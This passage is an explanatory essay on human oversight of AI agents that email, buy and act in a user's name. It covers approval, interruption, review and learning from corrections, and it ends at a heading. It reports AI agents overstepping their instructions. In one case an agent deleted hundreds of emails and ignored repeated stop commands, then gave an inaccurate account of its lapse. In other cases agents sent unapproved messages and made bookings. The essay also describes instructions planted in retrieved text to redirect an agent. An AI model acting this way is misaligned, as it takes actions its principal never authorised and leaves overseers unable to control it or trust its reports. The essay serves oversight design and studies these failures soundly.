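# Human oversight of AI systems that act in a person's name

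## What it means for an AI system to act in a person's name

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. The idea has roots in aviation and the control of autonomous weapons, where the overseer is a trained professional. The overseer of a personal AI agent is usually just its user.

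An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text. As Bhatia (2026) explains in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, a chatbot can draft an email, while an agent can look up the facts, write the email and send it. When a system does this, its actions reach other people. A stand-in is an AI system that acts towards others as the representative of one particular person. The principal is the person in whose name the stand-in acts.

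Several kinds of AI system already act in a person's name. Email assistants such as Instinct write and send messages for a user, and Instinct's tasks may include engaging third parties, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026). Purchasing agents can spend a user's money and sign contracts. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* distinguishes them from simple chatbots by this power to make binding commitments. Coding agents such as Claude Code make changes across a whole software project, often through the developer's own login, so the work appears under the developer's name. Proxies that vote or deliberate are further off, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a legislature in which millions of them debate and vote, each representing one citizen's views.

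### Acting for someone and standing in as someone

A travel agent and a lawyer both work on a client's behalf, but clients judge them differently. The travel agent succeeds if the client has a good trip. The lawyer also speaks for the client, and a court takes the lawyer's words as the client's position. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use this difference to sort AI agents into tools, which exist to bring about good outcomes, and representatives, which have a special duty to act as their client would. So a system can act for someone, in which case success means serving them. Or it can stand in as someone, in which case success means doing what they would have done. (Political theorists draw a related line between delegates and trustees.)

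The two standards can call for opposite actions. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a woman named Kate who is choosing where to eat. She values dinner at a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre old one, but she has about a 50% chance of a table at the new place and is certain of one at the old place. If, for example, the good dinner is worth 22 to Kate, the mediocre one 10, and no dinner 0, then trying the new place is worth 11 on average, so a system that aims at the best expected result will try it. Kate, however, prefers to play it safe and takes the certain table. An assistant that gambles on her behalf may well serve her better over a year of dinners, but it misrepresents her each time by taking a risk she would decline.

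Clatterbuck and colleagues do not settle which attitude to risk a tool should have, but they think the user's own attitude is the most plausible choice for an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings.

An AI system can do what a person would have done without being a perfect copy of them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for a procedure in which three to five people try to agree on a political question. Each participant writes an opinion, a mediating AI model drafts a joint statement, each participant criticises the draft, and the mediator revises it. The researchers fine-tuned language models (trained existing models a little further) to write a participant's part, and then had to decide what would make such a proxy faithful.

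Jarrett and colleagues judge a proxy by how its participation affects the outcome of a procedure. They compare the expected value to the participants of the result when the person takes part with that of the result when the proxy does. For a good proxy, the two values are almost the same in every procedure under consideration. They argue against testing whether the proxy produces the same words as the person, with the same probability, in every situation. That test is too strong because it penalises differences in phrasing that have no effect on the joint statement, and too weak because small deviations can compound over several rounds of exchange.

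This works well for mediation, where only the final statement counts. It works less well for private correspondence, because a friend who receives a curt reply minds the curtness, whatever the two of them end up arranging. People seem to sense this. In *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people about handing 12 everyday tasks to an AI system across 20 kinds of relationship. Acceptance was lowest in intimate and personal relationships and higher in social and professional ones, which the researchers attributed to concerns about privacy and trust.

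Most email assistants have to meet both standards, because they act for a person when they find a cheap flight and stand in as that person when they answer the person's sister. In both roles, an error is an action the principal would reject if they examined it with full attention and the relevant facts. Examples include booking a flight on the wrong date and warmly accepting an invitation the principal would have declined.

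### The four points at which a principal can step in

A principal can approve an action before it happens, interrupt it while it is under way, review it afterwards, or make a lasting correction to the system's behavior.

These points are close to what people do in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The researchers found developers setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing its work at the end. The sample is small and consists of heavy users, and the researchers expect less experienced people to have a harder time.

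Approval before an action usually takes the form of an approval request, a prompt asking the principal to allow one action before the system takes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including sending emails and making purchases. Under that rule, a stand-in that mostly sends emails would need approval for nearly everything it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, says that nobody can approve each action as agents carry out longer chains of them. It proposes placing human decisions at defined points according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and relaxing the approval requirements for agents that have shown themselves reliable. If the system asks only after it has done something irreversible, the principal is getting a notification and has no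 control, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

A principal can interrupt actions that take a while, for example by halting a negotiation after the second of six messages or cutting off a coding agent's access halfway through a job. Sending a single email leaves no time to interrupt. Even in long tasks, the principal has trouble keeping up because agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

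Reviewing the system's actions afterwards is the easiest form of oversight to fit into a working week. The principal can go through the sent folder on Friday and follow up on whatever looks wrong. How much this helps depends on whether the action can be undone.

All three of these deal with actions one at a time. If the assistant accepts invitations too eagerly, the principal can delete each acceptance or tell the system never to accept an invitation without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools let users refuse one action separately from ruling out a whole approach. A correction is a principal's edit, refusal or instruction that marks an action as wrong and says what should replace it. It becomes lasting through further training, which means any lasting change made to the stand-in from corrections, whether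 to its written rules, its stored memory or its model weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A correction can also teach the principal something. AI Frontiers describes a political proxy that guesses its owner's view on a new question and checks the guess. When the owner reports a mistake, there is reason for the system to consult more often, and the owner has a better idea of how far to trust it.

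A principal may do all of this and still let most errors through. Oversight is effective when it finds and fixes errors. Mitchell and colleagues insist that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluators measure error detection, the quality of interventions and how well people recover from mistakes, because the presence of an approval button is very little evidence that oversight works.

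### Why an uncaught error differs from a bad suggestion

Someone who gets an email from a colleague's address takes it as the colleague's own, because they have little else to go on. The AI system writes from the principal's account, and Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that it may not signal that it is an AI. Recipients also have a practical reason to hold the principal to the message. If "my assistant wrote that" always worked as an excuse, nobody could rely on a promise made by email.

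The law has long treated human agents similarly. When a principal's conduct leads a reasonable outsider to believe that an agent has authority, the agent's acts can bind the principal. Companies that supply AI agents also tend to make users responsible in their contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all actions the company's services take on the user's behalf, and warn that those actions may contain errors. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) make users responsible, from October 9, 2026, for features that perform autonomous actions for them.

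When a chatbot drafts a terrible email, nothing happens until the user sends it. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that chatbots affect society largely through human agents, so a person can catch bad text before it does harm. A stand-in sends its own messages, and no one reviews them first unless the principal makes a point of checking, so a principal who ignores a message has in effect let it go out.

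Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, recounts two cases from press reports. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that Instinct sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee. A chatbot that misunderstood him in the same way would have annoyed him for perhaps a minute. These anecdotes are little evidence of how often such things happen, but they illustrate the difference between a system that acts and one that only answers. Some mistakes are more serious than a $200 fee because, as Vogel says, a mistaken purchase may be refundable but an intimate disclosure cannot be taken back.

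Stanton and Yeh found out what had happened, but a silent error gives no outward sign, and only a well-aimed check reveals it. For example, a message might quote last year's price to a customer, who is pleased and accepts. Vogel cites a public record, kept by the security firm Manifold, of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. The record can only include incidents that somebody eventually noticed.

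### Two hundred messages a week

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, an assistant drafts 200 messages a week in its user's name, and 5% of them, or ten, are wrong. The user reads every message before it goes out and catches eight of the ten. The other two reach other people, which adds up to about a hundred a year.

Three quantities produce that result:

- The error rate, p, is the share of the stand-in's actions that are errors before anyone checks them. Here p is 0.05.
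- The checking rate, m, is the share of actions the principal examines. Here m is 1, because the principal reads everything.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of errors among examined actions that the principal notices. Here d is 0.8.

To catch an error, the principal has to examine the message and also notice what is wrong with it. The principal examines a share m of the errors and notices a share d of those, so the share of errors caught is m·d. The share that slips through is 1 − m·d. Multiplying by p gives the delivered error rate, the share of actions that reach the world as uncaught errors:

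delivered error rate = p(1 − m·d) = 0.05 × (1 − 1 × 0.8) = 0.01

One message in a hundred, or two in 200.

The error rate p determines how many errors there are to catch. If a better assistant lowered p to 0.025 and the checking stayed the same, one error a week would get through. The checking rate m is the share of messages the principal reads, and the detection rate d is the share of errors in those messages that the principal notices. A principal who carefully reads only half the messages catches four errors and lets six through. A tired principal who reads all 200 but notices only two errors in five also lets six through. Because the formula contains m and d only as a product, reading everything inattentively can do as much damage as skipping half the messages. Automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a machine that has so far worked well, can lower either rate.

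The formula assumes that the messages the principal examines are no more error-prone than the rest, so a principal who is good at picking out the risky ones will do better than it predicts. It counts a wrong meeting time and a leaked diagnosis as one error each. It also assumes that the principal checks messages before they are sent. If the principal reads them on Friday, after they are sent, all ten errors have already gone out, and the two the principal misses are only the ones nobody will follow up.

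The principal cannot see most of these numbers. They know that they read 200 messages and caught eight errors, but that result is equally consistent with ten errors and a detection rate of 0.8 or sixteen errors and a detection rate of 0.5. Two errors got through in the first case and eight in the second. An automated reviewer, a second AI system that allows or blocks the stand-in's actions in place of a person, saves the principal time, but its detection rate is also unknown. One way to measure a detection rate is to use planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted on purpose. If someone slips ten into the week's messages and the principal finds five, the principal's detection rate is probably nearer 0.5 than 0.8.

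## Deciding what counts as an error and which actions to check

A principal who thinks a draft is wrong may be comparing it with the message they would have written, the instructions they gave, or whatever would turn out best for them. These standards usually agree. For example, a principal wouldn't have booked a flight for the wrong date, asked for one or gained from it. When the standards disagree, the same message is an error by one and a success by another, so the error rate p has no definite value until the principal picks a standard.

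### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have had a version of this argument about elected representatives for centuries. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes for whatever the trustee judges best. Edmund Burke defended trustees in a speech to the electors of Bristol in 1774, telling them that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, prompted a language model to act in each role and compared the resulting votes.

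They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. In the delegate role, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. In the trustee role, it estimated how good a yes vote and a no vote would be for that voter, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. A formula then added up the six scores for each option:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose, for example, that a policy scores 40 for a voter in the first five years and 70 in every later period, while rejecting it scores a steady 60. With α at 0.5, the totals are about 108 for yes and 118 for no, so the trustee votes no. With α at 1, they are 390 and 360, and the trustee votes yes. (The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term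 score, and averaged the results.)

On contested policies, trustees that gave weight to the long term moved towards the model's own default, meaning the answer it gives when no voter is specified. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee, while GPT-4o's figures were 63% and 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, the trustees moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

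Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between better decisions on settled questions and more bias on open ones, but a single tendency could explain both results. The models' defaults agreed with the experts on every settled question, so a model that has to judge what is good for someone may mostly give the answer it would have given anyway. This is a problem for a stand-in that acts as a trustee, because very few of the questions in a person's inbox have an expert consensus behind them.

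### Predicting what a person would do

A delegate has the opposite problem, because it needs to know its principal very well. Jarrett and colleagues judge a proxy by the outcome a group reaches with it. They tested theirs on data from 1,662 online discussions among people in the UK, replacing the participants' written criticisms of a draft statement with criticisms from a language model. A separate model then estimated how much each participant would agree with the final statement.

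Proxies fine-tuned on such discussions lowered the estimated agreement little or not at all, even when they replaced everyone in the group. Models without that training did clearly worse. But an outcome test can be too easy to pass. When the researchers replaced just one participant, an AI judge found the final statements about equally close to the original whichever model had written the criticism. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that this is because the mediating system tends to disregard outlying criticisms. A bad proxy for someone the group would have ignored anyway does not visibly change the outcome. In one of their examples, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed with the draft and found it nuanced.

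The agreement scores also came from a model. Jarrett and colleagues accept that the real test of a representative is whether the person it represents endorses it. They built their proxies to simulate discussions and do not recommend them as replacements for accountable people.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared the proxy with the person directly. The proxy was a digital twin, a language model set up to answer as one real individual. They made each twin by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, economic preferences and reasoning. They then ran 19 preregistered studies, publicly committing to their measures beforehand. 1,784 people answered new questions, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job, and each person's twin answered the same ones. The studies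 measured 164 outcomes.

The twins were about 75% accurate, which sounds better than it is. The measure is one of distance: if a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. An average of 75% means that the twins missed by a quarter of the scale, or about a point and a half out of seven. It does not mean that three answers in four were right. The baselines are more revealing:

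| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's usual answers) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers about a person's character raised the model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points over what it achieved with age, income, politics and similar details alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people, improved to 0.20, which is still weak.

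Peng and colleagues found five distortions. The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the model's usual answers than to those of the people they represented. They relied on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their opinions were slanted towards trust in other people and in technology; for example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts were. They were also too rational, answering factual questions perfectly where real people made mistakes.

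These were surveys, and an assistant with ten years of someone's sent mail has better evidence. The models are also old now, although swapping in GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made no real difference at the time. The direction of the mistakes probably carries over. A system that has to guess what its principal would do will tend to guess what a more average and better-informed person would do, so the principal should check most carefully the matters where they know their own views are unusual.

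### Doing what the principal said

Instructions have a big advantage over predictions and interests because someone can read them. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes writing out a philosophy of corporate governance with Claude's help and then asking an AI delegate how to vote on a contentious shareholder proposal at Microsoft. The delegate recommended the vote its owner would have cast, for the same reasons, though one vote isn't much of a test. A second bot, meant to imitate ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote, agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals once it had the right prompt. But small changes to the prompt's wording shifted the agreement noticeably. A principal who writes "be accommodating with clients" may not realize how much the delegate's behavior depends on the word "accommodating".

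Instructions also leave a lot out. Someone who asks for a list of emails that could be deleted doesn't add "and don't delete them yourself", because a human assistant wouldn't need to be told. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether AI agents respect such unstated limits in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026). They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For each, they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions the principal had not authorised. In one case, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from its principal's account. The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent.

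Four models attempted each of the 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment did not block the unauthorised action, but every task could be completed without it, and the agent could ask a simulated principal questions. An AI judge then decided whether the agent had overstepped. A human who reviewed a sample of 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 97.

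The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. The tasks were all derived from situations in which some agent had already overstepped, so they were more likely to prompt overstepping than most of an ordinary week's email. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. However, the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they missed any other oversteps.

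The breakdown is more useful than the total to a principal deciding what to check. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished the job, so finishing the job is no evidence that an agent kept to its limits. More reasoning effort made no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%). Agents overstepped about as often when the unauthorised action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), and the difference could be chance. The principal therefore can't count on agents to be much more careful when the stakes are high, and has to take more care over those actions.

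### One angry message

Suppose a principal named Ruth has a contractor who misses his third deadline and emails her an excuse at eleven at night. If Ruth answered her own email, she would tell him that he had wasted a month of her life and not to come back. She would regret this by morning, because he is the only person who understands the half-finished wiring in her kitchen.

A perfect imitation of Ruth would send the angry message, but a real system probably wouldn't. Peng and colleagues found that twins matched their humans less well on questions where some answers are more socially acceptable than others, and that the twins seemed to prefer the acceptable answers. A system with this tendency would spare Ruth her regret, but only because it imitated her inaccurately.

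Ruth's instructions might determine what counts as an error. If she once told the assistant to be friendly and brief with tradespeople, its message should be both. But if she adds at 11:05 that it should fire the tradesman, her instructions conflict, and we need a further rule to decide which one counts.

An assistant that looks after Ruth's interests writes a firm note asking for a new date, as a sensible friend would advise. But the assistant has to decide that Ruth is better off getting her kitchen finished, when she might be better off getting rid of a man who lets her down every month. Judging by the results of Fulay and colleagues, it would probably give her the same advice it would give anyone.

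A message is an error if Ruth would reject it after a careful and informed look. The angry message is an error because she would reject it on Wednesday morning, with the wiring in mind. The tactful note may be one too, if she reads it and thinks that she is certainly not going to thank him for his patience. Ruth is the judge, as in the delegate model, but as in the trustee model, her mood at eleven at night doesn't decide the case.

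This answer is incomplete, because some people are honest only when they are angry, and what they say calmly the next morning is further from what they really think. The assistant doesn't have to resolve this. It can hold the message until breakfast and ask Ruth whether to send it, which delays it by about nine hours and leaves the decision with her. The worst thing it could do is send a softened version and let her believe that she has fired him.

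### Which actions deserve a check

Ruth's message is worth holding because it would be hard to take back, it would hurt someone else, and she has presumably never fired a contractor through an AI system before. Most messages have none of these features. A check is worth making when the expected harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes, and these features are a rough guide to that harm.

Some actions, such as sending a message to another person, cannot be undone, while others can be undone only for a limited time. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A daily check might have caught the purchase in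 time, but a monthly one would not have.

Harm to people other than the user deserves extra weight because they never agreed to the use of the assistant. If Ruth's assistant files her receipts in the wrong folder, the mistake harms Ruth, who chose to use it, but if it tells her sister's news to a mutual friend, it harms her sister, who had no say in that choice.

Novelty helps predict how likely an error is. A principal who has seen the assistant confirm 300 dentist appointments knows roughly how well it does that, but knows much less about how well it will write its first condolence letter. A familiar task can also become new when its scale changes, which is easy to miss.

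Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran into this problem in February 2026. She had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort email. She tested it on a small "toy" inbox before using it on her full one (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). It had worked well on the toy inbox for weeks and gained her trust (Landymore, *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*).

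In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". But her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Compaction removed the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

### Before, during or after

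Yue had arranged for the agent to get her approval before acting. When that failed, she tried to interrupt it while it was running. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening, she messaged it from her phone, first to ask what it was doing and then three times to tell it to stop. It kept issuing commands to clear out her old mail, so she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

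Both safeguards depended on the agent itself. The requirement to ask first was a sentence in the agent's working memory, and once that sentence was gone, nothing prevented the agent from deleting emails. The stop command was another message for the agent to read and act on. It would have been safer to give the agent an account that could label emails but not delete them, and to provide a way to cut off its access from the phone. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. This contradicts her explanation that compaction had erased the instruction. Language models can produce a fluent confession whether or not it is accurate, so the reply is poor evidence of what went wrong.

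Approval in advance is the only kind of check that can prevent a harm entirely. It is also the most burdensome, since the principal must attend to every action and everything waits while they are asleep or on a plane. There is some evidence that it helps when the agent asks. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated principal before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the framework, the reasoning effort and the type of task. However, the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more when the limit was easier to see. The simulated principal also answered every question correctly and never tired of being asked.

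Live interruption can prevent only what hasn't happened yet, and it requires someone to watch the assistant work, which leaves little time saved by having one. Delaying outgoing emails instead takes less of the principal's time. If messages wait in the outbox for a few hours, the principal can review them when convenient and remove the bad ones. But a delayed message still goes out unless someone objects, so the delay achieves nothing if the principal forgets to look.

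Later review takes the principal the least effort, because they can do it in batches and look at only a sample. It can't undo what has been sent, but it can catch a purchase within the refund period, prompt an apology while one would still help, and lead to a correction that stops the same mistake from happening 50 more times. It works well for small errors that tend to repeat, but is nearly useless once a diagnosis has leaked.

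### Fewer and larger decisions

Approving actions in advance would take less effort if each decision covered more. Claude Code asks its users to approve individual commands and, at times, a plan for a whole piece of work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the requests about single commands but reject 39% of the plans. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

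Users may reject plans more often than single commands because a plan contains more choices to object to, so the figures don't establish that users review plans more carefully. If a plan contains 16 choices, and a user would object to each 3% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users could therefore reject 39% of plans while giving each choice no more attention than they give a single command. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many choices a typical plan contains, but 16 is not unreasonable.

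More innocent explanations are also possible. Users may reject a plan because reading it changed their minds about what they want, which is a good use of a plan but has little to do with catching errors. And approving 97% of commands is right if 97% of them are fine. To know whether people are paying attention, we need to see what they do when something is wrong. Anthropic tested this for single commands with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command, but it gives no comparable figure for plans. Anthropic was also announcing an automated reviewer to take over most of these requests, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people handle them.

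Asking the principal to approve a plan is probably still better than asking about each action. One interruption replaces many, and some errors are visible only in the plan. If an assistant misunderstands which of two clients is getting a discount, each email it writes will look reasonable, and the principal is far more likely to notice the mistake in a plan that says "offer Hargreaves 15% off" than in the fourth email to Hargreaves. However, an agent may not stick to an approved plan, just as Yue's agent did not stick to its agreed terms. A plan needs limits that the software enforces, such as a maximum price or a fixed list of recipients. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

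### A checking plan for 200 messages

The principal whose assistant drafts 200 messages a week, ten of them wrong, can read every message or only selected ones. The example plan below for reading selectively uses invented numbers, based on the reasonable guess that unusual and delicate messages go wrong more often than routine ones.

| Messages | Number | Errors among them | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
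| Money, promises, private information, conflict, close family | 30 | 4 | Approve each one before it goes | 30 minutes |
| New recipients and new kinds of request, at low stakes | 40 | 3 | Hold in the outbox for a few hours and look through them | 20 minutes |
| Routine replies to known contacts | 130 | 3 | Send at once and read a random 20 on Friday | 10 minutes |

If the principal notices 80% of the errors in the messages they read before sending, 0.8 errors a week are still sent in the delicate messages and 0.6 in the new ones. All three errors in the routine messages are sent too, because the Friday reading happens after those messages go out, which brings the total to 4.4 a week.

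A principal who read all 200 messages and still noticed 80% of the errors would let out only two, so the selective plan is worse for someone with perfect stamina and nearly two hours to spare. The plan lets out fewer errors overall only if reading everything would lower the detection rate below 56%, since 10 × (1 − 0.56) = 4.4. It lets out fewer errors in delicate messages if the rate would fall below 80% at all. A principal who skims all 200 messages and notices 40% of the errors lets out 2.4 delicate errors a week, three times as many as under the plan. A principal who follows the plan lets out some wrong meeting times in exchange for leaking fewer secrets, and spends an hour checking.

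The assistant shouldn't decide which messages are delicate enough to check, because it will often misclassify the ones it has misunderstood, and nobody will see them. It is safer for the email software to apply crude rules, such as holding any message that goes to a new address, contains a sum of money, carries an attachment or is addressed to one of a dozen names. These rules will stop some harmless messages and miss some bad ones, but they still apply however long the inbox gets.

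The principal should approve delicate messages at a fixed time of day, preferably not late at night. When several messages belong to one project, such as arranging a dinner for twelve, the principal can approve a short plan with a budget and a guest list, then let through the messages that keep to it. After a major update, or when the assistant takes on a new job or a much bigger inbox, the principal should treat everything as new for a few weeks.

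The Friday sample mainly tests the guess that routine messages are safe. Twenty messages out of 130 will contain about half an error on average, so one Friday without errors is almost no evidence that they are safe. Ten Fridays cover 200 routine messages and should include four or five errors. If the principal has found ten by then, routine messages contain errors more often than the plan assumes, and some of them belong in the outbox with the new ones.

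## Turning corrections into further training

A principal who reads 200 messages a week and fixes the eight errors they catch will find about eight more the next week, because fixing a message doesn't change the assistant that wrote it. To bring the error rate down, corrections have to lead to some lasting change in the stand-in. The full loop has seven steps:

1. Record the action and everything the stand-in had to go on.
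2. Capture the correction and, if possible, the reason for it.
3. Establish whether the stand-in was wrong or the principal has changed their mind.
4. Choose where the change goes: a written rule, the stored memory or the model weights.
5. Test the changed stand-in on old cases.
6. Put it into use.
7. Keep a way back.

### What to record

Suppose a client invites Ruth to a meeting at six on a Thursday evening. Her assistant drafts an acceptance, and she changes it to a refusal before it goes out. A useful record contains the client's email, Ruth's calendar at the time, the rules and memories the assistant drew on, its draft, and her version. If the record has only the two versions of the reply, nobody can later work out why the acceptance was wrong.

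*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) writes such a record as a triple (x, y, y′), where x is the context, y the system's response and y′ the user's edited version. If the user leaves the response alone, y′ equals y. One edit can train a system in several ways. The edited version is an example of what to write, the pair shows that the user prefers the edited version to the original, and the amount of editing measures how bad the original was.

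Some products collect these records without asking the user anything. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud that learns from what programmers do with its suggestions. When the tool suggests code, it records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer alters that text or moves to another file, the tool takes whatever is now between the two passages as the right answer. Another language model trims this to the length of a single suggestion. Training on these answers raised the share of suggestions programmers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%.

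The method relies on people fixing whatever is wrong with a result they are responsible for. That is more plausible for code, which often fails visibly, than for email, where a message with the wrong price sends without an error. People also approve results they haven't read, and a system trained on approvals learns from those too.

### What a correction means

People rarely explain their edits. Ruth may have refused the meeting because she collects her son on Thursdays, because she is avoiding this client, or because she was tired. The assistant should learn something different from each of the first two reasons, and nothing from the third.

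*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that infers a user's preferences from their edits to its drafts. For each new task, the system finds the most similar earlier tasks, combines the preferences it inferred from them and uses the result to write a draft. If the user edits the draft heavily, the system uses a language model to infer which preference would explain the edits, and stores it for later tasks. In the main experiment, GPT-4 played a user whose preferences were hidden from the system and varied by type of document, such as short, informal emails to friends and structured ones to superiors. Over 200 rounds, the best versions reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing.

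The guesses were often poor. In those best versions, the inferred preference was closer to the right hidden preference than to the others in 48% of cases for summaries and 36% for emails, compared with 20% and 25% for random guessing. Gao and colleagues also tried two methods that inferred a single preference and applied it to everything. On summaries, these methods led to 20% and 35% more editing than no learning. An assistant that concludes from one refusal that Ruth dislikes evening meetings may therefore serve her worse than if it had learned nothing from the refusal.

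The assistant could usually settle the matter by asking. Ruth can answer "Is it Thursdays, or this client?" in five seconds, and her answer is more useful than a dozen unexplained edits. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns only from what users say in words. The system tries to work out whether a correction should last and where it applies, discards instructions that concern only the current task, and keeps a rule inactive if its meaning is unclear.

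### A mistake or a change of mind

Perhaps Ruth took Thursday evening meetings for two years, but her son has just started swimming lessons. In that case, the assistant read the evidence correctly, but the evidence is now out of date. Its earlier acceptances were fine, though nobody should use them as examples of what to do from now on. If the assistant had misread her instead, its earlier acceptances might be wrong too, and someone should review them.

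A user may make an edit because the agent got something wrong or because they have changed their mind, and the edit looks the same in both cases. In *HABERMOLT*, a report on a platform where AI agents debate on their users' behalf, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found that the platform had no way to distinguish the two. They suggest asking users which it was when they make the edit. This question is easy to add, and every agent that acts in a person's name should probably ask it.

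Asking questions in advance isn't enough, because users change their minds. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) consider a system that remembers a user's favourite drink as Coke when the user has moved on to Sprite. The system has no reason to ask, because it already has a clear answer. They prove that if the user never corrects the system after it acts, its errors grow in proportion to the number of actions it takes. If the user corrects the first error after each change and the system learns from the correction, there is at most one error per change. Questions in advance help when the system can detect that it lacks an answer. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question then halves the remaining chance of error, so three questions cut it to an eighth.

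One error per change is optimistic, because it assumes that the user notices the first one. If the user checks a fraction m of the replies and notices a fraction d of the errors in them, the average number of errors up to and including the first one caught is 1/(m·d). For a user who reads everything and notices 80% of errors, that is 1.25. For a user with the same detection rate who reads only 20 of 130 routine replies, m·d is about 0.12, and around eight wrong replies have gone out by the time the user catches one.

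The new preference may also come from someone other than the principal. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives the example of an agent that knows its user likes detailed technical explanations. In week six, the agent encounters a request for short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management or may want brevity only in certain meetings, or an attacker may have planted the request in a document the agent retrieved. An agent that accepts every such change is easy to hijack, but it can't adapt to its user if it refuses them all. The proposed system asks the user when it is close to undecided about whether to accept a change. An email assistant faces this problem constantly, since most of the text it reads comes from other people. An instruction such as "from now on, copy our accounts team on all invoices" should never become one of Ruth's preferences just because it arrived in her inbox.

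### Rules, memory and weights

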